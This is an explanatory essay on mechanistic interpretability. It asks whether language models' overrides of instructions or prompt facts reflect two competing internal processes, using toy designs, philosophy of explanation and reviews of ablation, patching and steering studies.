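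Suppose two routes favour "fonder", one from training and one that copies the saying from earlier in the prompt. Each can contribute 6 to $F$ ($a_1 = a_2 = 6$), while $N$ is 3. In the first column below, $F$ cannot exceed 6. In the second, the copying route contributes only when the route from training contributes nothing. In the third, the two contributions add.

| Disabled | $F$ with a ceiling | $F$ with a backup | $F$ with addition |
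|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model writes "fonder" unless both routes are disabled. If the routes' contributions add, measuring $F$ reveals each route even though the word stays the same. Mueller expects contributions in neural networks to usually add, and in 2024 knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

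Pre-emption has better support, since some attention heads in GPT-2 Small take over when researchers disable the heads that normally copy the name. Mueller says that ordinary ablation would find the first cause but not its backup. In the table, ablation finds neither, because the backup replaces the first cause's whole contribution. Ablation finds the first cause only when the backup replaces just part of that contribution.

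Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as disabling them where they are active. When both routes are inactive, activating either one raises $F$ to 6 in all three columns. Researchers can also disable several components together, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to try them all. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by disabling the main circuit first and looking for components that then become important. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did something similar in four models and found no strong, compact backup, though it notes that a more widely distributed one could remain.

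Watching only the final word hides other causes too. Mueller gives the case of a hiker who sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. A famous saying could similarly raise $F$ and trigger an equal rise in $N$, leaving the answer unchanged. In Pythia-70M, Mueller traced the causes of an internal feature for continuing number sequences, rather than those of the output, and found earlier features for numbers and numbered lists that the original circuit had left out.

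Ablation can create unusual states. If a pair of activations always lies on a circle, replacing both with their averages puts the pair at the centre, where it never naturally is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also cites evidence that some apparent self-repair comes from the step that rescales activations between blocks. So a network that recovers after an ablation doesn't necessarily contain a second process for the same job.

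### Checks for a claim of two sub-processes

A report on the swap that produces $(A, B) = (1, 2)$ should include how far the changed state is from the states that ordinary prompts produce at about those strengths, and how far those ordinary states usually are from each other. If such prompts exist, the researcher can compare their later activations, as well as their answers, with those that follow the swap. Otherwise, the claim about that combination depends on how the network behaves outside its normal range.

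Researchers should also report whether swapping and ablation agree. If lowering $A$ by a swap makes "fonder" less likely, disabling what normally produces $A$ should have the same effect. Disabling the learned direction itself is not an adequate test. In the numerical example, replacing the component along $v$ with its average turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which activates the dormant direction again. Holding $d$ at its average changes nothing, which correctly indicates that the network wasn't using $d$. If an ablation has no effect, researchers should look for a backup before concluding that the swap was misleading.

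Finally, the researcher should trace the ordinary pathway upstream and downstream. Makelov and colleagues found that the heads known to signal name order write to the residual direction they studied, and that the heads that copy names read from it. The MLP block contributed only weakly to that signal on ordinary runs, and its contribution became strong and reversed only after the swap. For the memo trap, the parts that respond to the saying should write $A$, the parts that respond to the instruction should write $B$, and the parts that compare their strengths on ordinary prompts should carry the effect of the swap.

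## What makes two processes conflict

Suppose one part of a network writes $A$, the strength of the familiar ending, another part writes $B$, the strength of the instructed ending, and later parts read both. The network then has two distinct sub-processes, but they need not conflict. If the instruction asks for a quote that ends in "fonder", both support the same word. They might also be active on different prompts, or one of them might have no influence on the answer. Showing that they conflict requires ruling out all three possibilities.

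### From distinct to conflicting

To conflict, both sub-processes have to be active on the same prompt. A sub-process is active if its strength differs from its neutral value, which is its strength when its own input is missing. For $A$, this is the strength on an unfamiliar sentence, and for $B$, the strength on a prompt without an instruction. Neutralising a sub-process means setting its strength to its neutral value. This value is 0 in the examples below, but in a real network 0 may be an unusual state.

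The sub-processes also have to favour different words. Testing this takes two extra runs of the same prompt, one with $A$ neutralised and one with $B$ neutralised. If the network writes "heavy" in the first and "fonder" in the second, the sub-processes are opposed. A prohibition such as "don't say beans" doesn't favour any particular word, so the test for it only requires the network to write something other than "beans" when the familiar sub-process is neutralised.

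Opposed strengths still don't compete if only one of them affects the answer. For example, a network might compute its answer from the margin and also hold a copy of $A$ that it doesn't use. The sub-processes therefore have to meet at a point where changing either strength can change the answer. The changed values should also occur together on ordinary prompts.

Finally, the two-process model has to hold for new sayings and new instructions, and it has to predict the results of interventions better than the best single-process model. The same restrictions should apply to both models' alignment maps. For example, if the two-process model can use two directions in the residual stream, the single-process model should be able to use a two-dimensional subspace.

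To choose between the two-process model and a single-process rival, researchers should compare their predictions for the same physical changes to the network. Comparing each model's interchange intervention accuracy on its own variables would be misleading, because a rival whose only variable is the final answer can score 100%. Copying everything that determines the answer also copies the answer. When a researcher copies the direction assigned to $A$, the two-process model predicts the answer from the new $A$ and the old $B$. A single-process rival also predicts a definite answer, whether it treats that direction as carrying the whole decision or nothing relevant.

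### One distribution at the end

The single distribution over next words is compatible with two processes because it can be the place where they meet. Suppose that one path adds $A$ to the logit for "fonder", another adds $B$ to the logit for "heavy", and the only other possible word, "stronger", has a logit of 0. The softmax function then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{fonder})}{P(\text{heavy})} = e^{A-B}.$$

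With $A = 3$ and $B = 2$, the probabilities are 70.5% for "fonder", 25.9% for "heavy" and 3.5% for "stronger". The network computes one distribution, but the logits for "fonder" and "heavy" come from separate paths.

A single MLP block could produce the same numbers by processing the saying and the instruction together and adding 3 to one logit and 2 to the other, so the numbers are not evidence for two processes either.

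### Four designs with the same answers

The conditions are easier to assess on four small designs that behave identically. The familiarity $s$ of the saying and the force $c$ of the instruction can each be 1, 2 or 3, which gives nine prompts. All four designs output "fonder" if $s > c$ and "heavy" otherwise.

- *Comparison.* One path computes $A = s$ and another computes $B = c$. The network writes "fonder" if $A > B$.
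- *Gate.* A detector sets $g$ to 1 if it registers the instruction and to 0 if it misses it. When $g = 1$, the network doesn't compute the familiar ending, so $A = 0$ and $B = c$. When $g = 0$, $A = s$ and $B = 0$. A famous saying makes the instruction harder to register, so $g = 1$ only if $c \ge s$. The last step compares $A$ with $B$ as in the comparison design.
- *Margin.* The network computes $D = s - c$ in one step and writes "fonder" if $D > 0$.
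- *Lookup table.* The network identifies which of the nine prompts it has received and writes the answer stored for that prompt.

In the first two designs, the network writes "stronger" if $A$ and $B$ are both 0. The table shows what happens on the prompt with $s = 3$ and $c = 2$, where the instruction is to write "heavy" but every design writes "fonder".

| Change | Comparison | Gate | Margin | Lookup table |
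|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fonder | fonder | fonder | fonder |
| Set $A$ to 0 | heavy | stronger | no separate $A$ | no separate $A$ |
| Copy a value from the prompt with $s = 2$, $c = 1$ | copying $A$: heavy | copying $A$: fonder | copying $D$: fonder | copying the entry: fonder |
| Set $B$ to 3 | heavy | heavy | no separate $B$ | no separate $B$ |
| Set $g$ to 1 | no detector | heavy | no detector | no detector |
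| New prompt with $s = 5$, $c = 4$ | fonder | fonder | fonder | no stored answer |

Only the comparison design meets all the conditions. The margin design and the lookup table have no pair of strengths that could oppose each other, and the lookup table also fails on new prompts.

The gate is the easiest to mistake for a conflict, because it has two sub-processes that favour different words. But on this prompt the override happened because the detector missed the instruction, so the gate never computed any support for the instructed ending, "heavy". Setting $A$ to 0 shows this, since the network then writes "stronger", not "heavy". Setting $B$ to 3 changes the answer to "heavy", but no ordinary prompt makes $A$ and $B$ both positive in the gate, so this result doesn't show that $B$ was active.

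Prompts where the model obeys the instruction provide a similar test. With $s = 1$ and $c = 2$, both designs write "heavy". If a researcher then sets $B$ to 0, the gate writes "stronger". The comparison design writes "fonder", because $A$ was active all along.

In some networks, the gate may only move the conflict into the detector, since $g$ depends on both the saying and the instruction. The same conditions apply to the detector. There is a conflict over whether to register the instruction if the detector compares two strengths that researchers can change separately, but not if it computes $c - s$ in one step.

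Overrides can be more common for familiar words even when the saying has no effect on the detector. Suppose a model misses 45% of prohibitions, whatever the forbidden word is. When it misses one, it writes the word with its usual probability $P_0$, so it breaks the rule with probability $0.45\,P_0$. This is 4.5% for a word with $P_0 = 0.1$ and 44% for a word with $P_0 = 0.98$. We would therefore expect roughly the violation rates Rana reports, 5% for unlikely words and 44% for very likely ones, even if the two processes did not compete.

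How an engineer should fix a network's overrides depends on its design. Weakening the familiar sub-process helps in the comparison design, but in the gate design it replaces one wrong word with another, so the engineer should improve the detector instead.

### Different algorithms on different inputs

The gate uses two algorithms but never uses both on the same prompt. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a method for describing networks that switch like this. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ from 1 to 10, then used distributed alignment search to find which quantities each layer represented. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, causal models with a variable for one number or for a partial sum were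 only partly accurate. The best partial sum was $X + Y$, probably because the network processes tokens from left to right and can't use $Z$ when it processes $Y$.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) dealt with partial accuracy by searching for the largest set of inputs on which every swap between two members succeeded. Pîslar and colleagues consider that standard too rigid and instead divide the inputs into groups, each with its own causal model. For example, a network might add $X$ and $Y$ first if $X$ is at most 3, add $Y$ and $Z$ first if $X$ is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once if $X$ is larger. On any input, only one model's variables have values.

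One of the available models is trivial, because its only variable is the complete sum. It was perfectly accurate in every layer, but it leaves the computation unexplained. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a combined model by the share of inputs that it explains in some other way:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

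Combining models helped most when the researchers required high accuracy. In a second task with 64 possible inputs, GPT-2 Small evaluated logical expressions such as "not (true and not false)". When every swap had to succeed, the individual models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, individual models and combinations both covered all the inputs.

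A combined model of this kind fits the gate because it can assign prompts where the network registers the instruction to one model and the rest to another. It cannot describe the comparison design on a prompt where $A = 3$ and $B = 2$, because it requires one of the two variables to be empty. So if one model fits half of the memo-trap prompts and another model fits the other half, this is evidence that the network switches between algorithms, not that they conflict. To show a conflict, a researcher has to find both strengths in the same run.

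The middle layers of the addition network are ambiguous for the same reason. Pîslar and colleagues infer that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs, but a layer might also hold several partly computed quantities at once for a single input, which their method can't represent.

Their method of grouping inputs would also need to change to work on sayings. It groups a fixed list of inputs by checking which swaps succeed, so it gives no rule for inputs outside that list. The addition task has only 1,000 possible inputs, so the list can include them all. To group new sayings, researchers would need something they can measure in advance, such as $g$.

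### Real patterns

Even in the comparison design, an analyst can describe the network with a margin and an idle variable instead of $A$ and $B$, so the conflict may come from the analyst's choice of variables.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. For example, listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on" followed by a few exceptions takes far fewer. Different observers can find different real patterns in the same data. One might use a simple pattern and tolerate many errors, while another uses a complicated pattern with fewer errors, and both could make money betting on the next dot. Dennett argues that two accounts of a person's beliefs could likewise be equally successful and still disagree about important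 cases, with no deeper fact to settle which is correct.

If the data are only the nine answers, this reasoning allows us to describe them with or without a conflict. The comparison and the margin are equally short descriptions of those answers, so each describes a real pattern.

The result changes if the data include interventions, because which description is shorter then depends on what the network computes. Dennett has reason to include them, since he says that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power that experimenters can test by manipulating variables. In the comparison design, $A$ can be copied from any of the nine prompts into any of the nine, which gives 81 interventions. If the network computes $A$ and $B$ separately, the rule "fonder if the new $A$ exceeds the old $B$" predicts all 81 results, while a model on which the copied value carries the whole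 margin needs a list of 24 exceptions. If the network computes only $D$, the model with the margin predicts all 81 results and the rule with two strengths needs the 24 exceptions.

This doesn't settle whether to use the pair $A$ and $B$ or the pair made up of a margin and an idle variable, because both pairs describe the stored state equally briefly. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion, under which a short program must be able to translate the physical system into the pattern. This would exclude an alignment map with a separate entry for every swap, but not the idle variable, which takes one line of arithmetic to define. Researchers still have to check which pair of variables the saying and the instruction influence selectively.

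Dennett also shows that different processes can produce nearly the same pattern. He made one set of striped pictures by printing regular bars and adding noise, and another by scattering dots around five centres and sharpening the edges. He says it can be rational to ignore the difference and use the simplest description, even when we have good evidence about which process made a picture. By the same reasoning, someone who only wants to predict overrides can usefully talk about conflict even if the network has a gate, though the description would not be literally true of the network.

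### Boundaries and interests

Craver (2013) argues in *Functions and Mechanisms* that we can't describe what a part of a system does for the whole without deciding what matters to us about the system. He quotes Stephen Toulmin's view that the same process can count as a mechanism from one point of view and as a function from another. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* similarly claims that convention partly determines where one mechanism ends and another begins.

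The number of processes an analyst finds in a network depends on where they draw boundaries and what they want to explain. If they draw one boundary around everything between the prompt and the next word, they will find a single process, but if they draw separate boundaries around the paths to $A$ and $B$, they will find two. These descriptions are compatible because the larger process contains the two smaller ones. An analyst asking why the network wrote "fonder" and not "heavy" has a reason to separate $A$ from $B$, while one asking why it wrote an adjective at all might group them together, since both support an adjective.

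None of these decisions affects what the network writes when a researcher sets $A$ to 0. As Woodward argues about choosing variables, an analyst's interests determine the question but not the answer. Perspectivalism would be a greater threat if an analyst could find two conflicting processes in any network by moving the boundaries. The margin design is a counterexample because, after the input, everything in it that depends on the saying also depends on the instruction.

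### Simplification

In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta asks more broadly whether all models of the brain are false or deficient, given that none can represent a neural system in full. According to *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta holds that scientists do learn about the brain by manipulating simplified versions of it, such as model organisms, but shouldn't assume that the patterns in their models exist in the brain itself.

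In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Figdor objects that a simplified model can be accurate about what it includes. A free tourist map leaves out most of a town, but the famous landmarks are roughly where the map puts them. Chirimuuta replies that the map preserves the relationships that matter to tourists, whereas artificial neural networks leave out features of the brain that matter for cognition, such as the structure of neurons.

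That reply concerns networks as models of brains. When the network is the object of study, researchers can run it in full and check whether anything the two-process model omits would change that model's predictions. The model only has to predict correctly what happens when $A$ or $B$ changes.

In the exchange with Figdor, Chirimuuta makes another, more troublesome argument. People can't make sense of relationships in more than about ten dimensions, so neuroscientists reduce their data to fewer. The processes involved in a task probably have more dimensions than that, especially outside the laboratory. Memo-trap prompts are also a laboratory simplification. If researchers vary only the familiarity of the saying and the force of the instruction, two variables may be enough to describe the results, even if the network's output normally depends on many others. Researchers should therefore test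 the two-variable description on long conversations, in other languages and with several instructions at once. If it works only on memo-trap prompts, the conflict may still be real, but the claim should be limited to those prompts.

### Separateness by degrees

The conditions so far treat two sub-processes as either separate or not, but in a real network each will probably influence the other a little. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible compared with those inside them. He describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the others, while the whole building takes days. Over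 those days, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperatures in the building.

Simon represents the building as a table of heat flows between cubicles. The numbers are large for pairs in the same room and no larger than some small $\varepsilon$ for all other pairs. The smaller we require $\varepsilon$ to be, the fewer systems count as nearly decomposable.

The same idea applies to the memo trap. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the instruction weakens the familiar ending and the saying weakens the instructed one:

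$$A = s - \varepsilon c, \qquad B = c - \varepsilon s.$$

If the network writes "fonder" whenever $A > B$, this cross-influence never affects its ordinary answers, because

$$A - B = (1 + \varepsilon)(s - c).$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, this is the comparison design. When $\varepsilon = 1$, $B$ always equals $-A$, so the network has two copies of a single margin. All values of $\varepsilon$ in between give the same answers on all nine prompts.

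Swaps do reveal the difference. For six of the 81 swaps of $A$, a model without cross-influence predicts an answer that matches neither original prompt's answer.

| $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary answers that match the comparison design | Distinguishing swaps predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 0.1 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.5 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| 1 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The value of $\varepsilon$ is a fact about the network, and researchers can estimate it by changing the saying and measuring how much $B$ moves. The analyst decides only how much cross-influence to tolerate, since any exact cutoff at which the network stops having two processes would be arbitrary. A researcher who wants a rough explanation might accept 0.1, while an engineer who plans to remove one sub-process might not.

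Simon's distinction between the short run and the long run also applies to networks, with layers in place of time. Suppose that in every layer each strength falls by 2% of the other. The instruction's effect on $A$ is then about 20% as large as the saying's after 10 layers, and about 51% as large after 28. The sub-processes could therefore be nearly separate if they meet in layer 10 but thoroughly mixed if they meet in layer 28, so anyone reporting $\varepsilon$ should state which layer it describes.

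Effects can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that non-linearity makes it harder to separate the influences of connected subsystems, because small initial differences can lead to large differences in the outcome. The one swap that fails at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is a mild example. Without cross-influence, this swap makes the two strengths exactly equal, so even a tiny amount of cross-influence changes the answer. Researchers who report $\varepsilon$ should also report how often the two strengths are nearly equal on ordinary prompts.

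We also have less reason to expect near-decomposability in networks than in nature. Simon argues that complex systems evolve much faster when they can form from stable smaller assemblies. In his example, a watchmaker who builds watches from ten-part units loses little work when interrupted, while one whose unfinished watches fall apart takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. This argument doesn't directly apply to networks, because training usually adjusts all the weights together and doesn't have to assemble finished parts.

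Simon leaves open whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchic or whether it only looks hierarchic because we overlook the parts that are not. A similar bias could affect research on overrides. Linear methods are good at finding two nearly separate strengths but poor at finding a tangled computation. Published cases may therefore make conflict seem more common than it is, unless researchers also report the prompts and models where they looked for two strengths but did not find them.

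## What experiments on language models show

Researchers have done many relevant experiments on a related case, in which the prompt contradicts a fact that the model learned in training. For example, a prompt might state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" corresponds to the familiar ending and "London" to the instructed one, so $A$ can stand for the strength of the remembered answer and $B$ for the strength of the prompt's answer. The conditions for a conflict are the same, even though a false statement is not an instruction.

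### Remembered facts against the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, combined 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts. To find relevant attention heads in Pythia-1.4b, they calculated the difference between each head's contributions to the logits of the true and false capitals. They chose a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19. They then multiplied each head's value vectors, which hold the content it copies from earlier positions, by a constant.

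Multiplying the memory head's vectors by −0.7 raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% (88% in the abstract) and lowered the share of remembered answers from 43% to 4%. The other interventions had much smaller effects. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of remembered answers only to 50%, and strengthening the in-context head raised the share taken from the prompt by 12 percentage points.

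Multiplying the head by −0.7 reverses its effect instead of just removing it. If the head normally adds 2 to the remembered answer's lead, switching it off lowers that lead by 2, but multiplying it by −0.7 lowers it by 3.4. The 86.2% therefore doesn't show what the model would do without the head. The search for heads has a similar ambiguity, because a head can favour "Warsaw" over "London" either by promoting "Warsaw" or by suppressing "London".

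One result does suggest that familiarity works through this head. The model originally gave the remembered answer more often for countries that were common in its training data, and this dependence disappeared after the intervention. But the intervention failed when the same heads and factors were used on CounterFact, a dataset with many kinds of fact. Both remembered answers and answers from the prompt became rarer, and invalid answers became more common.

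*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested each model on 10,000 CounterFact prompts, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small repeated the false answer 96% of the time. In early layers, the remembered answer was easiest to read from activations at the subject ("iPhone"), and the false one at the word "Google". This is consistent with two sub-processes that have separate inputs, but the evidence comes from reading activations without changing them.

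Two late heads accounted for about 70% of the total support for the remembered answer over the false one. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple". Multiplying these heads' attention to "Google" by 5 made the remembered answer win about 50% of the time instead of 4%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three heads raised the remembered answer's rate from 30% to about 50%. These interventions seem to have lowered $B$ more than they raised $A$. The heads also take their input from the prompt's answer, so they are not a sub-process for recalling facts.

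Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced the main effect and found that random heads in the same layers didn't produce it. When they replaced the false statement with a true one, strengthening the heads by a factor of 10 reduced correct answers to below 70% in both models. Heads that suppress only falsehoods should have little effect on a true statement, so these heads seem to suppress copying in general.

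Campregher and colleagues also noticed that the subject contained the right answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. For example, "Apple A5" contains the name of its developer. With a factor of 10, GPT-2 answered correctly on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others, where 45% of its answers were neither the remembered word nor the false one.

That 45% matters for the question of conflict because, if recall is active and the prompt merely outweighs it, weakening $B$ should bring out the remembered answer. GPT-2 could complete all these sentences correctly without the false statement, but on prompts without a hint it mostly failed once the copying was suppressed. The gate design likewise produces neither word when a researcher removes the winning strength. The evidence of recall was somewhat better in Pythia-6.9B, where correct answers on prompts without a hint rose from about 30% to 40%.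 Some of its heads also promoted different answers depending on the topic. One promoted the prompt's answer for locations and the remembered answer for languages.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, steered newer models in both directions with a single vector. They placed a false answer either in a sentence that was irrelevant to the question or in one that stated it as a fact. With $\mu_{\text{irr}}$ and $\mu_{\text{rel}}$ for the average activations in the two cases, the intervention was

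$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{irr}} - \mu_{\text{rel}}).$$

With $\alpha = 30$, the share of remembered answers on one set of questions rose from almost zero to 66% in Gemma2-2B, about 74% in T5Gemma-2B and 25% in OLMo-2-1B. With $\alpha = -3$, the models copied from the prompt more often. The researchers could induce copying by intervening at the subject, the false answer or the last token. Recall returned only when they intervened at the false answer, and the text became less fluent.

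Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, but they tested the two with different prompts. The experiments that induced recall used prompts that stated the false answer with authority, while those that induced copying used vague prompts that only mentioned it. A network with one decision variable could show the same asymmetry. If it started 20 units from the threshold on the first kind of prompt and 2 units on the second, it would need a push ten times as large on the first. Unequal starting points don't explain as well why recall returned at only one position.

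The vector may also control a gate, since it represents whether the prompt's statement is relevant. At the position where it restored recall, it reduced later attention to the false answer and increased attention to the subject. According to Farahani and colleagues, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models for this choice and found a one-dimensional "knob" in one layer that controls it. Like the steering direction that Lou and colleagues found, this knob is consistent with either description.

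*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) extends patching and ablation to conflicts between two memorised facts. Both answers then depend on the same question, so it is harder to change the prompt in a way that affects only one.

### A forbidden answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, gave Llama-2 chat models explicit instructions to complete a factual sentence truthfully in one word, but not to say a particular word. If the sentence is about which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, the instructions conflict when the forbidden word is "California" but not when it is "Florida". On average, the odds of a model giving the right answer were more than 1,000 times lower when that answer was forbidden than when a wrong one was.

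In Llama-2-7b-chat, the final vector at the last token is the sum of 1,057 outputs, which come from the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. Let $r_i(p)$ be the output of component $i$ on prompt $p$. The researchers took a prompt $p_n$ that forbids a wrong answer and a matching prompt $p_c$ that forbids the right one. They replaced one output in the sum for $p_n$ with its value on $p_c$ and measured the change in the right answer's log-odds, $\mathrm{LO}$:

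$$\mathrm{LO}\Big(r_i(p_c) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(p_n)\Big) - \mathrm{LO}\Big(\sum_j r_j(p_n)\Big).$$

Replacing the 35 most important outputs together, from 28 heads and 7 MLP blocks, reproduced the full suppression. The number of components hardly changed with model size. It was 36 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

The components varied widely. The most important head gave 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, while the head ranked twelfth gave it 0.04%. A head outside the group of 35 attended to the forbidden word more than the twelfth-ranked head did, and also suppressed it more. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how even one head directs its attention, and they compare the whole mechanism to messy heuristics.

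This variety is compatible with a single variable for suppression, because many different contributions can add up to one strength. The suppressing heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, so the strength of the suppression depends on the fact as well as the instruction. This dependence is a bigger difficulty for a two-process model, which needs an arrow from recall to suppression to describe it. A single process that combines recall and suppression would also produce it.

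The replacement experiment shows that the 35 outputs are enough to override recall when recall would otherwise determine the answer. It doesn't show that recall stays active on prompts that forbid the right answer. To test that, a researcher would remove the suppression on those prompts and see whether the right answer returns. The test should also let later components respond to the change, which they can't do when only the final sum is altered.

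### Conflicting instructions

More recent studies use two explicit instructions, usually one in the system prompt, where a developer sets rules, and one in the user's message. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. Given only one instruction, every model complied at least 94% of the time on average. When the instructions conflicted, compliance with the system prompt ranged across models from 10% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96%.

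Each instruction therefore favours its own answer when the other is absent. Two opposed sub-processes would produce this behaviour, but so would a network that computes only a margin.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The best one predicted which instruction Llama-3.1-8B would follow, with an accuracy of 97% averaged over the two outcomes. A classifier given only the type of instruction, the wording styles and who gave which instruction reached 80%, so the activations contain more information about the outcome than these labels do. But which instruction wins depends only on whether $A - B$ is positive, and a network with a single decision variable also represents that. The classifier's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the losing instruction has a separate strength.

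One study steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of its 41 conflicts, with 768 responses for each setting. Adding the average of four classifier directions in layer 12 raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only coherent responses. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%, so a direction can predict the outcome well without giving much control over it.

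The results for individual conflicts are more informative than the average. With list styles and greetings, steering worked whichever of the two instructions was in the system prompt. With JSON and verb tense, it worked in one arrangement but had almost no effect when the instructions were swapped. We would expect this if, in those two conflicts, steering along the direction pushed the model towards one format or tense regardless of who had asked for it.

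Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to measure each instruction's influence separately, also in Llama-3.1-8B. One prompt had a system instruction to write at least 10 sentences and a user instruction to write fewer than 5. For the words of each instruction, Zeng added up the direct contributions of all attention heads to the logit of the first predicted token. In 25.61% of system–user conflicts, the two totals had opposite signs, meaning that one instruction raised the logit while the other lowered it.

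The true share of conflicts could be higher, because the first word of an answer may suit both instructions. For example, a long answer and a short one can both begin with "The". Opposite signs don't establish two processes either, since the terms in $2s - 3c$ also have opposite signs. Separate words don't guarantee separate inputs, because the user's message comes after the system prompt, and activations at the user's words may already contain information about the system's instruction.

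Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, turned this measurement into an intervention. They selected heads in which the user's instruction contributed more than the system's. In those heads, they multiplied the value vectors $v_t$ at the system instruction's positions by a number above 1 and those at the user instruction's positions by a number below 1. If $m_t$ is the multiplier at position $t$ and $a_t$ is the attention to that position, the head's output becomes

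$$o = \sum_t a_t\, m_t\, v_t.$$

Changing one multiplier does not change the other terms in that sum. On one set of prompts, the method raised compliance with the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.1% to 74.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. On another set, it raised compliance from 4.9% to 92.0% in Llama-3.1-70B. The method could also work against a model's usual preference. When one instruction was attributed to a chief executive and the other to an intern, it cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with the chief executive from 42.1% to 14.9%.

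These effects are large, and an engineer could use them without knowing how many processes there are. They are weak evidence about the number of processes because the main experiments strengthened one instruction and weakened the other at the same time. The method also resembles wording one instruction more firmly and the other more mildly in the prompt, which would change a margin-only network's answer too. Strengthening one instruction and weakening the other in separate experiments, and measuring the support for both answers, would better test selective influence.

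### A model with three mechanisms

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) compared a causal model that has several mechanisms with simpler causal models. Their task involves no conflicting instructions. A prompt contains a list of what several people love and a question about one of them. In the example below, the question is what Tim loves in the original prompt and what Ann loves in the source prompt.

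| Place in list | Original prompt | Source prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the source into the original. Three proposed mechanisms predict three different answers:

- *Positional.* The network stores a place in the list. Ann is second in the source, so the answer is the second food in the original, "jam".
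- *Lexical.* The network stores the name in the question. In the original, Ann goes with "ale".
- *Reflexive.* The network stores a pointer to the answer. The source's answer is "pie", which also appears in the original.

If the copied state is irrelevant, the answer remains "tea". No two explanations predict the same word, unlike in many memo-trap swaps.

A swap that produces "pie" might have copied the finished answer rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers used a source whose answer, "cod", was missing from the original list. The model answered "cod" when they copied the layer after the one used in the main experiments, but not when they copied the earlier layer. The earlier layer therefore held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original list.

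With lists of 20 groups, the place favoured by each mechanism could vary independently, which gave $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations. The researchers made 150 swaps for each combination and fitted a model in which the three contributions add. If the mechanisms favour places $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the logit for the item in place $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_L(i_L)\,[i = i_L] + w_R(i_R)\,[i = i_R].$$

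The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$, because the positional signal also favours neighbouring places. The other two terms each affect only one place. The table gives the similarity (1 is a perfect match) between the predicted and actual probabilities in gemma-2-2b-it. Each group in this task had three items, and the columns show which item the question asked for.

| Causal model | First item | Second item | Third item |
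|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional only, exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Positional only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the gap between 0.95 for the full model and an average of 0.44 for the positional model with an exact place. The bell-curve version is a fairer comparison because it has the same flexible positional term as the full model. The full model still scores 0.12 to 0.26 higher, which is good evidence for more than one mechanism. The researchers found a similar mixture in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

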